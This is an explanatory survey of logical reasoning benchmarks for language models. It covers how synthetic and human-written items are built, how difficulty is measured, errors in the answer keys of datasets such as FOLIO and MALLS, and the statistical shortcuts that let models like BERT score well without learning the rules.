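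Items are harder when the model must also prove its answer. Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of Google's T5 on items up to depth 5 to write the answer and the whole proof in one pass. On closed-world items at depth 5, 99.9% of its answers were correct, but only 89.3% of its proofs were. A copy trained only to depth 3 got 72.9% of the answers and 27.4% of the proofs right at depth 5. Another model, also trained only to depth 3, produced one inference at a time and added it to the context before making the next. It got 98.9% of the answers and 87.8% of the proofs right at depth 5. Producing one inference at a time avoided most of the loss of accuracy on items deeper than those in training, and chain of thought later helped larger models in a similar way.

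The size of the search space had a much larger effect on 2024 models. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model in the ZebraLogic comparison, solved 32.6% of the puzzles overall, 22.5% of the medium ones, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the extra-large ones. Models weaker than GPT-4o mini solved fewer than 5% of the medium puzzles. These figures do not predict the performance of current reasoning models well.

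LogiNumSynth can be used to compare difficulty settings. Its "easy logic" items have proofs of depth 1 to 3 and one condition per rule, while its "hard logic" items have proofs of depth 4 to 6 and two or three conditions per rule. Its "hard numbers" items use operands between −100 and 100 and more complicated formulas. The table shows accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Items | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
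|---|---|---|---|
| Easy logic, easy numbers | 92.0% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Easy logic, hard numbers | 79.0% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Hard logic, easy numbers | 59.4% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Hard logic, hard numbers | 38.8% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Extreme logic, hard numbers | not tested | 38.5% | 54.8% |

Harder logic lowered GPT-4o's score by about 33 points, and harder numbers lowered it by 13. The two reasoning models lost less than a point with harder logic but about seven with harder numbers. A curator who had tuned the generator to challenge GPT-4o would have made the logic harder, but harder numbers would have challenged DeepSeek-R1 more.

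The last row shows that these reasoning models did have a limit in 2025, but not what caused it, because its items combine proofs of depth 7 to 10 with three to six conditions per rule and, at depth 10, 150 facts and 50 rules. Long proofs with hard numbers also produce enormous values. In one item from the ordinary hard set, a model applied every rule correctly but then added 48 to −15,388,716 instead of subtracting it. It got no credit for the answer but five-sixths of the credit for its reasoning steps, which Liu and colleagues score separately.

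There is less evidence on the effect of distractors alone. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2026) summarizes a study in which medium-sized models struggled with distractors even in two-step chains, unless they had trained on such items.

### Logical phase transitions

Depth ignores much of what makes a formula complicated, such as its connectives and quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, propose a measure that includes them:

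complexity = √(Σ weight × count + 2 × steps)

The sum runs over the logical operators in the item. "And" and "or" have weight 1, negation and quantifiers 2, "if … then" and "if and only if" 3, and exclusive "or" 3.5. Exclusive "or" has the highest weight because it tends to force the reasoner to consider separate cases. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for values that correlated well with model accuracy, so the weights are not purely theoretical.

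The item about Bob has four universal rules, which contribute 8 for "all" and 12 for "if … then". Two uses of "and" add 2 and two inference steps add 4, so the complexity is √26, or about 5.1. Removing the distractors would lower it to √14, or about 3.7, without changing the proof. The measure therefore combines the difficulty of the proof with the amount of irrelevant material.

Zhang and colleagues sorted items into nine bins of rising complexity and tested 16 models on them. Each item has three possible answers, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

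| Model | Bin 1 | Bin 3 | Bin 5 | Bin 7 | Bin 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 55.2% | 40.3% | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 74.9% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.0% | 87.4% | 70.1% | 59.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3% | 87.3% | 71.8% | 48.1% | 46.9% |

They conclude that accuracy stays stable and then collapses at critical thresholds, which they call a "logical phase transition" by analogy with water freezing. Qwen3-14B fits this description fairly well, falling from 70.1% accuracy in bin 6 to 32.0% in bin 8. "Collapse" overstates the decline for most of the other models, which lost accuracy more or less steadily from one bin to the next. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3.1 were still above chance in the hardest bin.

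The thresholds also differ between models, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. The 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 have two critical ranges, but the 1B and 27B versions have only one. Qwen2.5-14B did better overall than Qwen2.5-32B. So a curator can use the measure to rank items, but not to predict where a new model will fail.

The full complexity measure ranks items by difficulty only slightly better than a count of inference steps. Before the square root is taken, it correlates with accuracy at −0.391, compared with −0.370 for the step count alone. The measure does capture more than length, because accuracy fell from 77.8% to 49.6% as complexity rose among items with roughly 14 to 18 premises.

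Prompting Qwen2.5-7B for a chain of thought raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 75.5% on low-complexity items, but only from 38.6% to 39.4% on high-complexity ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of an intrinsic limit, which seems premature. They ran the open models in a compressed form, and the outputs whose lengths they report had at most 415 tokens (word fragments), far fewer than a reasoning model usually writes. GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on Jiang and Zhai's queue items once it could reason at length, which suggests that such limits can rise considerably.

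### Vocabulary and wording

Two items with identical logic can differ in difficulty because of their wording. Clark and colleagues replaced each word in one of their datasets with a random word, using the same replacement throughout, which removed the grammar but preserved the logic. After training, RoBERTa scored 83.3% on this version, compared with 99.3% on the original.

Crowd workers also rephrased the sentences. For example, "Bob is cold" could become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". A model trained only on template sentences scored 66.6% on the rephrased items, and 25.4% on those of depth 4. A model trained on both kinds of sentence scored 98.8%, so most of the difficulty came from unfamiliar wording.

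RuleTaker has three templates for rules. LogiNumSynth has 338 templates in all, 222 of them for stating the value of an attribute, and combines several to express one rule. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then rewrites each sentence to make it more fluent. LogiNumSynth's vocabulary has 7,944 names, 1,366 attributes and 976 relationships, compared with a few dozen words in RuleTaker.

The sentences are more varied, but they aren't natural. The program draws attributes at random from a list of ordinary words, producing sentences like "Susana's low attribute is recorded as -8". The experiments vary the logic and the numbers but not the number of templates, so they don't measure how much the extra variety affects accuracy.

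### The case for and against reverse construction

Generating items by program has practical advantages over writing them by hand. New items cost almost nothing, and a simple design can yield a huge number of them. Maltoni and Ferrara's generator can produce about 469 billion different items, though each only tests whether one letter leads to another through five arrows such as A → B. Curators can also make a harder version of a dataset by changing a setting. And because the program has the proof as well as the answer, it can grade the steps. Saparov and He kept PrOntoQA's sentences so simple that a program can convert a model's chain of thought back into logic and check whether each step is valid and whether it helps to reach the conclusion.

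The most common argument for reverse construction is that it guarantees a correct answer key. This is true of the formulas if the program has no bugs, but RuleTaker's program had one. Under the closed-world assumption, the rules "If Bob is not kind then Bob is rough" and "If Bob is not rough then Bob is kind" allow Bob to be either rough and not kind or kind and not rough, and they don't determine which. RuleTaker's program was supposed to reject such rule bases, but Tafjord and colleagues found that it had accepted a few, and they regenerated the data.

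The English can also be wrong when the formula is right. In one example from LogiNumSynth's rewriting prompt, the formula adds 8 but the template sentence has "a subtraction of 8". The language model also sees the formula, so its rewritten sentence correctly describes an addition. If the model had seen only the template sentence, the item would have had a wrong answer key.

More natural wording makes the answer key less reliable. In one of RuleTaker's rephrased items, "Charlie is green" became "Charlie has green teeth". The item is still scored as if Charlie were green, although a careful reader would not conclude that from the new wording. Templates avoid this problem but sound formulaic, so curators have to give up some certainty about the key to get natural language.

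The main weakness of reverse construction, though, is that the formula is written first and the text is then made to match it. In a template item, "All rough people are green" corresponds to only one formula, and a model that has learned the pattern can read it off. SATBench's stories are more colorful, but each one still comes from a ready-made list of clauses. Template items hardly test whether a model can decide which statements matter, what they assume, and whether "most" or "usually" is strong enough for the conclusion, as a person reasoning about a contract or a news report must.

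The formal language also limits what the items can be about. RuleTaker allows at most one variable per rule, so it can't state that a father's father is a grandfather, and it can't express "most birds fly". Clark and colleagues note that a generator can also miss types of problem that its language does allow. On their largest set of hand-written rules about electrical circuits, a copy of RoBERTa trained on problems up to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while a copy trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors made by the copies trained to greater depths involved a kind of false statement that the generator had rarely produced.

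Randomly generated items can also contain statistical features that reveal the answer. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained small models without showing them the intermediate steps, the models tended to memorize items or exploit these features instead of learning the rules.

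## How are human-written items collected, and are their answer keys right?

Exam writers, crowd workers and most expert annotators start with the text, whereas the generators in the previous section turn a formula into text. Human-written items have more natural English, but no program has worked out their answers in advance, so a person has to decide on the key and may get it wrong.

### Exam questions

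For LogiQA, Liu and colleagues downloaded 13,918 questions and their answers from the official website of China's National Civil Servants Examination. They dropped questions that did not have exactly four options, needed an image or table, or contained the words "underlined" or "sort sentences". After they removed duplicates, 8,678 questions remained. Five translators put these into English, and three proofreaders sent back any translation they rejected. A later version has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues.

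In one LogiQA question, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher Tony. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. He would visit Tony only if they had an appointment, and they had none. The correct option is that Mark didn't drive. Without an appointment he didn't visit Tony, so he went to the gym, which means he didn't drive.

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions collected from websites and books. About 91% come from actual GMAT and LSAT exams, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and the rest from practice exams. The original questions had five options, but Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each to stay within fair-use rules. This raises the expected score from guessing from 20% to 25% and must sometimes remove the most tempting wrong option, so the items are probably a little easier than the originals.

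The LSAT also had a section of analytical puzzles. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, took 2,046 of these from nearly 90 exams held between 1991 and 2016. In one of them, seven directors, A to G, each serve on committee X or committee Y, under these rules:

- If A is on X, B is on Y.
- If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
- F and G are on different committees, and so are A and E.
- If G is on X, so is B.

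The question asks what could be true if D and F are both on X. C must then be on Y, because otherwise D would be on Y, and G must be on Y because F is on X. The other directors can be arranged in three ways. In one of them E is also on Y, so the correct option is "C and E both serve on the Y committee". A program can check this key by trying all 128 ways to divide seven people between two committees.

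Most ReClor answer keys can't be checked without judgment. For example, one question says that drivers who choose to use headlights at all times have fewer collisions, but that making headlights mandatory does not reduce the total number of collisions. It asks which option would most help to resolve the discrepancy. The key is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. This is a good answer, but a curator who copies the question has to trust the examiners' judgment that it helps most.

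Exam questions cost little to collect, but curators can't order more of them or adjust their difficulty. Translation can also damage a question. One LogiQA item defines children's products as products intended for play or use by children aged 12 or younger. The answer key is comic books for children of about 10, but another option, milk powder for infants, seems to fit the definition too. The Chinese wording may rule out food, but the English version gives no indication of that.

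Human scores can help curators find suspect keys. Three postgraduates averaged 86% on 500 LogiQA questions. At least one of them was right on 95% of the questions, so all three missed about 25. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same question only once or twice. The 25 questions are therefore either unusually hard or wrongly keyed, and an audit could start with them. ReClor's human scores are less useful for this. Ten graduate students averaged 63% on 100 of its questions, and Yu and colleagues set the best possible score at 100%, on the grounds that they had included no ambiguous questions.

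### Crowd-written items

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, created αNLI by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They took five-sentence stories and kept only the first and last sentence of each. Workers wrote a short middle sentence to explain how the story got from one to the other. Other workers made the story implausible by adding or removing up to four words in the middle sentence. In each test item, the model chooses between a plausible middle sentence and an implausible one.

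Workers earned 7 cents for each plausible sentence and 10 cents for each implausible one, or about $14 an hour. The training set has 72,046 plausible and 166,820 implausible sentences, so it must have cost at least $21,700. Paying workers gave the curators far more text than any exam could supply, at the difficulty they asked for.

The most common problem is a wrong option that is also plausible. Bhagavatula and colleagues give the example of Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The intended explanation is that the store had only corn tortillas, but a rude cashier would also explain his frustration. When workers examined the wrong options in 1,000 test items, they found that 22.2% of these options made a coherent story. The key for such an item depends on which story is *more* plausible, which people can reasonably disagree about. When several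 workers answered each test item, their majority vote matched the key 91.4% of the time.

### Expert-written stories with formulas

FOLIO took the most labor per item of these datasets. Schoelkopf and colleagues report that it took 980 hours to produce 487 stories with about 1,430 conclusions, or about two hours per story. The annotators were students and researchers who had studied first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". They wrote each sentence twice, in English and as a formula.

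For 304 of FOLIO's stories, annotators opened random Wikipedia pages until they had an idea for a topic, then wrote a story from scratch. For the other 183, a program chained *syllogisms* (arguments with two premises, such as "All M are P" and "All S are M") into a logical template, and annotators replaced the letters with real things. More than a third of the stories therefore began as program-generated templates, although people wrote all the sentences.

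Reviewers found factual errors or bias in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote those stories. Some of the repairs are rather artificial, such as changing a claim about all science fiction to one about all the science fiction "that Dan knows". Reviewers also added premises that people take for granted, such as that if place A is inside place B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Finally, an inference engine, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, checked that the formulas were well-formed and led to the labels in the answer key.

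Computer science students who knew formal logic agreed with FOLIO's key on 95.98% of the test items, while high school and community college students agreed on 61.82%. Either the items are hard for people without training or the key depends on a strict reading of English that most people don't use, and the two scores don't show which.

### Answers that give themselves away

An *annotation artifact* is a statistical feature that item writers accidentally introduce and that helps a model find the answer without reasoning. For example, if writers tend to make the correct option longer, a model can learn to pick long options.

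Yu and colleagues tested ReClor for artifacts by fine-tuning five models, including GPT-2 and BERT, on the answer options without the passage or question. The models scored between 41.7% and 43.2% on the test set, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual clues were weak, with correct options only slightly longer on average (23.06 tokens against 21.82). The word "motive" was in a correct option 65% of the time, but it appeared only 23 times in the training data.

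Yu and colleagues then used these five models to split the 1,000 test items. They trained each model four times with different random starting points. An item went into the easy part if at least one model got it right all four times. The easy part has 440 items, and the hard part has the other 560.

| Tested on | Input | Easy part | Hard part | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | whole item | 73.0% | 23.8% | 45.4% |
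| RoBERTa-large | options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | whole item | 75.5% | 40.0% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, first trained on school reading exams | whole item | 78.9% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
| Graduate students | whole item | 57.1% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

RoBERTa-large scored 31 points above chance when given the whole item and 18 points above when given only the options, so much of its apparent reasoning may have come from artifacts. Yu and colleagues conclude that models of the time were good at exploiting biases but far from real logical reasoning.

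The split exaggerates this a little. The hard part leaves out the items that options-only models got right, so similar models should do badly on it. RoBERTa-large scored below chance there when it saw only the options. The easy part also contains some items that the models guessed correctly by luck. Yu and colleagues calculate that a guesser would get the same item right four times in a row only 0.39% of the time, but that assumes independent guesses, and four copies of a model trained on the same data tend to make the same ones. An item in the easy part can still require reasoning from someone who doesn't notice the clues. The students did no better on the easy part than on the hard part, though they answered too few questions for the comparison to mean much.

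Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on LogiQA. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92% without the passage, and they concluded that the bias was weak. But the model scored only about 10 points above chance with the passage, so the test could not have detected much bias.

Crowd workers leave artifacts too. In αNLI, BERT chose the right middle sentence of a story 59.5% of the time without seeing the rest, where guessing would give 50%. Bhagavatula and colleagues had already used a model to select the sentence pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

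### The 2026 audit of FOLIO and MALLS

FOLIO is easier to audit than an exam dataset because a reviewer can compare each sentence with its formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* for FOLIO's validation split and for 100 test items from MALLS, a set of about 28,000 English sentences that GPT-4 paired with formulas. MALLS has no conclusions to judge. Researchers use it to train and test models that translate English into logic.

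Two reviewers with mathematical training, a PhD student and a research fellow, each reviewed half of the instances and then checked the other's half. They initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO instances and 7% of MALLS instances, and settled these cases by discussion.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Instances reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
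| – broken syntax or symbols | 29 (10.5%) | 3 (3%) |
| – wrong meaning | 88 (32.0%) | 39 (39%) |
| Ambiguous English | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

Some of the errors are tiny. In a FOLIO story about a school club, one formula uses the symbol `highSchoolDance` and another uses `highSchoolDances`. The English says that inactive club members chaperone the dances and that people who chaperone them are not students. It follows that the inactive members aren't students, but a solver can't derive this because it treats the two symbols as unrelated.

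Errors of meaning are more common. MALLS has the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The original formula was

∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))

This means that every relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, so a restful week on the sofa would prove that the sofa has a view. The arrow points the wrong way. The corrected formula puts the scenery and activities before the arrow and "relaxing" after it:

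∀x (Vacation(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x) → Relaxing(x)))

People had already checked the MALLS test items, but the instructions they followed partly caused the errors. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that the guidelines allowed either "all" or "some" when a sentence didn't explicitly indicate which it meant. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the checkers could accept a formula meaning that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim. The guidelines also accepted "there is something that, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim". That formula is true even in a world without turtles, because anything that isn't a turtle satisfies it.

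The 42.5% for FOLIO is the share of instances, not sentences, with at least one wrong formula. The 275 instances are 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 single-sentence conclusions. Brunello and colleagues estimate that if each wrong instance had only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the roughly 640 sentences would be wrong. The real rate is probably higher, because some stories, including the one about the school club, have errors in several sentences.

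Brunello and colleagues also ran the original formulas through Z3, a widely used solver, to see which conclusions they supported. Z3's answer differed from FOLIO's label 18% of the time, mostly because of faulty formulas. In about 2% of cases, the label relied on background knowledge that the story did not state. It is unclear how these errors got past FOLIO's original check. Schoelkopf and colleagues used a different engine and wrote their own converter for it, which may have handled some formulas differently.

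The reviewers changed 17 of the True, False and Unknown labels. They describe this as 8.4% of the entire dataset, but it is 8.4% of the 202 conclusions and 6.2% of all 275 instances. Counting only the conclusions makes more sense, since stories have no labels.

### Ambiguous sentences

Brunello and colleagues called a sentence ambiguous if a reader could defend two formulas that mean different things, even with a fixed list of symbols. Some patterns came up repeatedly:

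| Sentence | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals. | At least one pet isn't a mammal. | At least two pets aren't mammals. |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds. | A pet could be both. | No pet is both. |
| An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission. | Every organization with such a mission is non-profit. | The same, and no other organization is non-profit. |
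| The cube is red. | There is a red cube. | There is exactly one cube, and it is red. |

An ambiguity can change the right answer. Suppose the premises are "Every vumpus is either red or round" and "Sam is a red vumpus", and the conclusion is "Sam is round". The conclusion is False if "either … or" rules out being both, and Unknown if it allows both.

Schoelkopf and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by always using "either … or" to mean one or the other but not both. For a plain "or", they expected the model to work out the meaning from context. The rule keeps the annotators consistent, but it appears only in their guidelines, so a model has to guess it. A curator could remove the guesswork by writing "but not both" or "or both" each time, though the style would suffer somewhat.

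Judgments of ambiguity are uncertain, because the two reviewers disagreed about ambiguity on 10.2% of FOLIO instances and 13% of MALLS instances, more often than they disagreed about errors.

### Translating a sentence or judging a conclusion

Researchers use FOLIO for two tasks, and the audit affects them differently. In the translation task, a model writes a formula for an English text, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the formula in the key. A correct translation fails if the key is wrong. Brunello and colleagues tested three models on this task with the old and the corrected formulas:

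| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The gains on FOLIO range from 11 to 23 points. The corrected key doesn't account for all of this, because the models also received a corrected list of symbols to use, which should have made the task easier. Gemma gained the most on both datasets, so the errors had also hidden much of its lead over the other two models. Its accuracy with the corrected formulas was 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS, counting only the sentences that the reviewers considered unambiguous.

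Most logical reasoning benchmarks use the judging task, in which the model reads the English story and labels the conclusion True, False or Unknown. A wrong formula affects this task only if it led the annotators to a wrong label. Brunello and colleagues did not retest models on this task, so the gains of 11 to 23 points don't apply to it. But because of the 17 wrong labels, a model that judged every conclusion in the validation split correctly would score only about 92% against the old key. *HyperLogic* reports that leading models score within 1.5 points of one another on FOLIO, so that many wrong labels could easily change their order.

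### Using a model to find the errors

Reviewing every formula by hand is slow, so Brunello and colleagues also tested a faster method. A language model reads the sentence, the formula and the list of symbols. It answers "yes" if the formula is correct, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. If it answers "no" or "?", it also proposes a formula, which replaces the original. A human then reviews the instances from most to least suspect, starting with answers that the program can't read, followed by "?", "no" and "yes".

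With Gemma as the judge, a reviewer would need to check about 20% of FOLIO instances to get 90% of the formulas correct, compared with 76% if they reviewed the original formulas in random order. For MALLS, the figures were 5% and 76%. Much of the reduction comes from the model's own corrections, which fix many formulas that no human checks. The order of review also helps, because if Gemma retranslated everything from scratch and the reviewer then checked formulas in random order, they would still need to check 61% for FOLIO and 29% for MALLS.

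The method works because the model rarely rejects good formulas. Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO instances as wrong. It approved about half of the instances in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were right. To test whether the method damages good data, Brunello and colleagues also ran it on 213 formulas from logic exercises that an automatic checker had already confirmed. The method made at most 5% of them wrong.

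These results come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrects every instance perfectly. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the two in the audit initially disagreed about 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas. With GPT-4o mini as the judge instead, the reviewer would have to check about 46% of FOLIO to reach the same accuracy. Because the method needs a formula to check, curators can't use it directly on LogiQA, ReClor or αNLI, where the key is only a letter or a choice between two sentences.

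## Are synthetic items easier than human-written ones?

LogiGLUE's 2023 fine-tuning results suggest that synthetic items are much easier than human-written ones. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Flan-T5-large, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters, on each of LogiGLUE's ten training datasets. They tested each copy on new items from its own dataset and then on all ten datasets.

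| Training dataset | Origin | Training items | Guessing | Accuracy on own dataset | Rescaled for guessing | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbductionRules (animals) | synthetic | 23,100 | about 0% | 100% | 100 | 50.9% |
| RuleBERT-Union | synthetic | 56,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 99 | 34.6% |
| ProofWriter | synthetic | 69,814 | 50% | 99.4% | 99 | 23.4% |
| CLUTRR (robust) | synthetic | 10,100 | 6% | 97.2% | 97 | 50.2% |
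| LogicNLI | synthetic | 16,000 | 33% | 82.6% | 74 | 31.5% |
| αNLI | human-written | 169,654 | 50% | 78.3% | 57 | 44.0% |
| αARCT | human-written | 2,420 | 50% | 72.3% | 45 | 45.0% |
| FOLIO | human-written | 1,004 | 33% | 66.7% | 50 | 46.4% |
| ANLI | human-written | 162,865 | 33% | 61.2% | 42 | 21.0% |
| LogiQA | human-written | 7,376 | 25% | 37.9% | 17 | 43.3% |

The hardest synthetic dataset was easier than the easiest human-written one, and accuracy averaged 95.8% on the synthetic datasets and 63.3% on the human-written ones. But as the last column shows, no copy averaged more than 51% over all ten datasets, and the copies trained on synthetic items did no better (38% on average) than those trained on human-written ones (40%). The copy trained on ProofWriter scored 99.4% on ProofWriter itself, which implies an average of only about 15% on the other nine. Some of that failure probably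 comes from the labels, since a model that has learned to write only "True" or "False" can't name a family relationship.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Differences in training set size don't fully explain the scores. Three of the human-written datasets are small, and the copy trained on FOLIO had only 1,004 items, but the copy trained on ANLI's 162,865 items scored 61.2%, while the one trained on CLUTRR's 10,100 scored 97.2%. Extra training material also did little for LogiQA. Luo and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 2, write out reasoning for LogiQA's training questions, and kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. Training on 3,000 or 6,000 of these worked solutions made almost no difference, and training on 15,000 raised accuracy from 37% to 41%.

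The "rescaled" column corrects for guessing by dividing the points above chance by the points available above chance, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. It assumes that FOLIO kept its three labels. The correction widens the average gap between synthetic and human-written items from about 33 points to about 52, because guessing is much more likely to succeed on αNLI, whose copy had two sentences to choose from, than on CLUTRR, whose copy had 16 family relationships.

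Errors in the answer key matter more, but they can't account for a gap this large. When several workers answered each αNLI test item, their majority vote matched the key 91.4% of the time, and an audit found 8.4% of FOLIO's labels wrong. Even if the models got all of those items wrong, that would explain roughly 8 or 9 points on each dataset, but they fell 22 and 33 points short of a perfect score.

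Selection is a more likely explanation for the gap. Bhagavatula and colleagues used a model to choose αNLI's hardest sentence pairs, and the workers who wrote ANLI's items were trying to fool a model. Nobody had filtered the synthetic datasets in this way, so part of the gap comes from comparing items selected to be hard with unselected ones.

The synthetic test items also resemble their training items far more closely, because the same program generated both from the same templates and a small vocabulary, whereas two exam questions may share only their format. Luo and colleagues suspected that the synthetic datasets contained patterns a model could learn without learning the logic.

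### One model for all ten datasets

LogiT5, a Flan-T5-large model trained on all ten datasets at once, averaged 80.9%. Luo and colleagues describe this as 30 to 60 points better than the single-dataset models. That comparison favors LogiT5 because each single-dataset model had not trained on nine of the ten datasets. When each single-dataset model is tested only on the dataset it trained on, the average is 79.5%, which reduces LogiT5's advantage to 1.4 points.

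The gains were concentrated in a few datasets. LogiT5 scored 74.0% on FOLIO, 7.4 points more than the specialist model (about 15 extra correct answers), and beat the specialists by 5.8 points on LogicNLI and 4.9 on αARCT. It did slightly worse than them on αNLI and ANLI, which already had plenty of training items. Fine-tuning LogiT5 again on each dataset raised the average by only 0.4 points. Training one model on all the datasets can therefore conveniently replace ten models with one, and it helps when a dataset is small, but it did not close the gap between synthetic and human-written items.

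### How a model can score 95% without learning the rules

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used a small family of problems called SimpleLogic to explain how near-perfect scores on synthetic items can mislead. Each problem is about a person named Alice and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Some adjectives are given as facts ("Alice is smart"), and rules connect the adjectives ("If smart and cautious, sad"). Each rule has one to three conditions, a problem has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and the proof takes at most six steps. The model must say whether the facts and rules prove that a given adjective describes Alice.

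BERT, the language model that Zhang and colleagues tested, is large enough to solve all of these problems. They proved this by setting its parameters by hand. The first layer converts the text into a convenient form, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, adding any adjectives that the rules now allow. A model with n layers can solve every problem that takes up to n − 2 steps. They built the 12-layer version, and it solved every SimpleLogic problem of depth 10 or less. So if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, the cause is its training, not its size.

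To train it, they needed a way to sample problems. Picking uniformly from all possible problems is useless, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- **Rule-priority** sampling chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to have, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer.
- **Label-priority** sampling decides first which adjectives are true of Alice, then adds random facts and rules that agree with that decision.

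Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but each produces some kinds more often than others. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 items with each method and trained BERT on them. The table shows accuracy by reasoning depth. The test items in the last row come from label-priority sampling, changed slightly to give each statement more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
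|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-priority, more proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

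At depth 6, changing the sampling method cut BERT's accuracy from 95.5% to 57.3%, not much better than chance. The rules of logic were the same in both tests, so BERT can't have learned them. Training on both kinds of item helped at first, but the model failed again when the sampling changed slightly.

BERT had instead learned statistical features, the simplest of which is the number of rules. Suppose Alice is smart, and the rules are "If smart, evil" and "If smart and cautious, sad". Nothing shows that Alice is cautious, so "Alice is sad" is False. Adding the rule "If evil, cautious" makes it True. An extra rule can turn False into True but never True into False, because an existing proof still works. Problems with more rules are therefore more often True, however the curators sample them. In the rule-priority data, about half of the items with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of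 those with 80 rules.

Zhang and colleagues removed this clue by discarding items until True and False were equally common at each number of rules. They kept only 339 of the 2,322 items with 80 rules. They had to generate ten times as many items as they kept, and they stopped at 80 rules because going up to 110 would have required over a hundred times as many. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on label-priority items of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model trained on the original data lost 7 points at depth 6 when tested on balanced items, which confirms that it had been using the clue.

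Other statistical features still predict the label, and they predict it better in combination. If a share p of some group of items is True, a curator who balances the group by discarding items has to generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. In the rule-priority data, 90.8% of items with exactly 15 facts are True, so the factor is about 5.5. Among those that also have a certain average rule length, 97.5% are True and the factor is 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises the share to 99.1% and the factor to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that discarding items cannot remove all the statistical features from such data.

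Editing items is more efficient than discarding them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used SimpleLogic's generators but paired each problem with a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, their program deletes facts or rules until the proof breaks, then adds others to keep the counts about the same. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They also found that forward chaining on unprovable problems tended to run out of new conclusions after only a few steps, a clue to the answer that earlier work had missed.

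Their small models were trained on rule-priority items and tested on label-priority items. For models also trained to write out their steps, adding the paired problems raised accuracy on immediate answers by about 7 points, and by about 9 points on proofs deeper than any in training. For models trained only to answer immediately, the pairs made no clear difference at the depths seen in training. Models still had to write out their reasoning to do well on the deeper proofs.

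### Does this apply to current models?

The SimpleLogic finding applies only in part to current models. BERT trained on hundreds of thousands of items from one generator and had to answer in a single pass. A current model is usually tested on a benchmark without training on it first, so it has had no chance to learn that generator's clues, and a reasoning model can write out forward chaining one rule at a time. A high zero-shot score on SimpleLogic would therefore be much better evidence of reasoning than BERT's 95.5% was.

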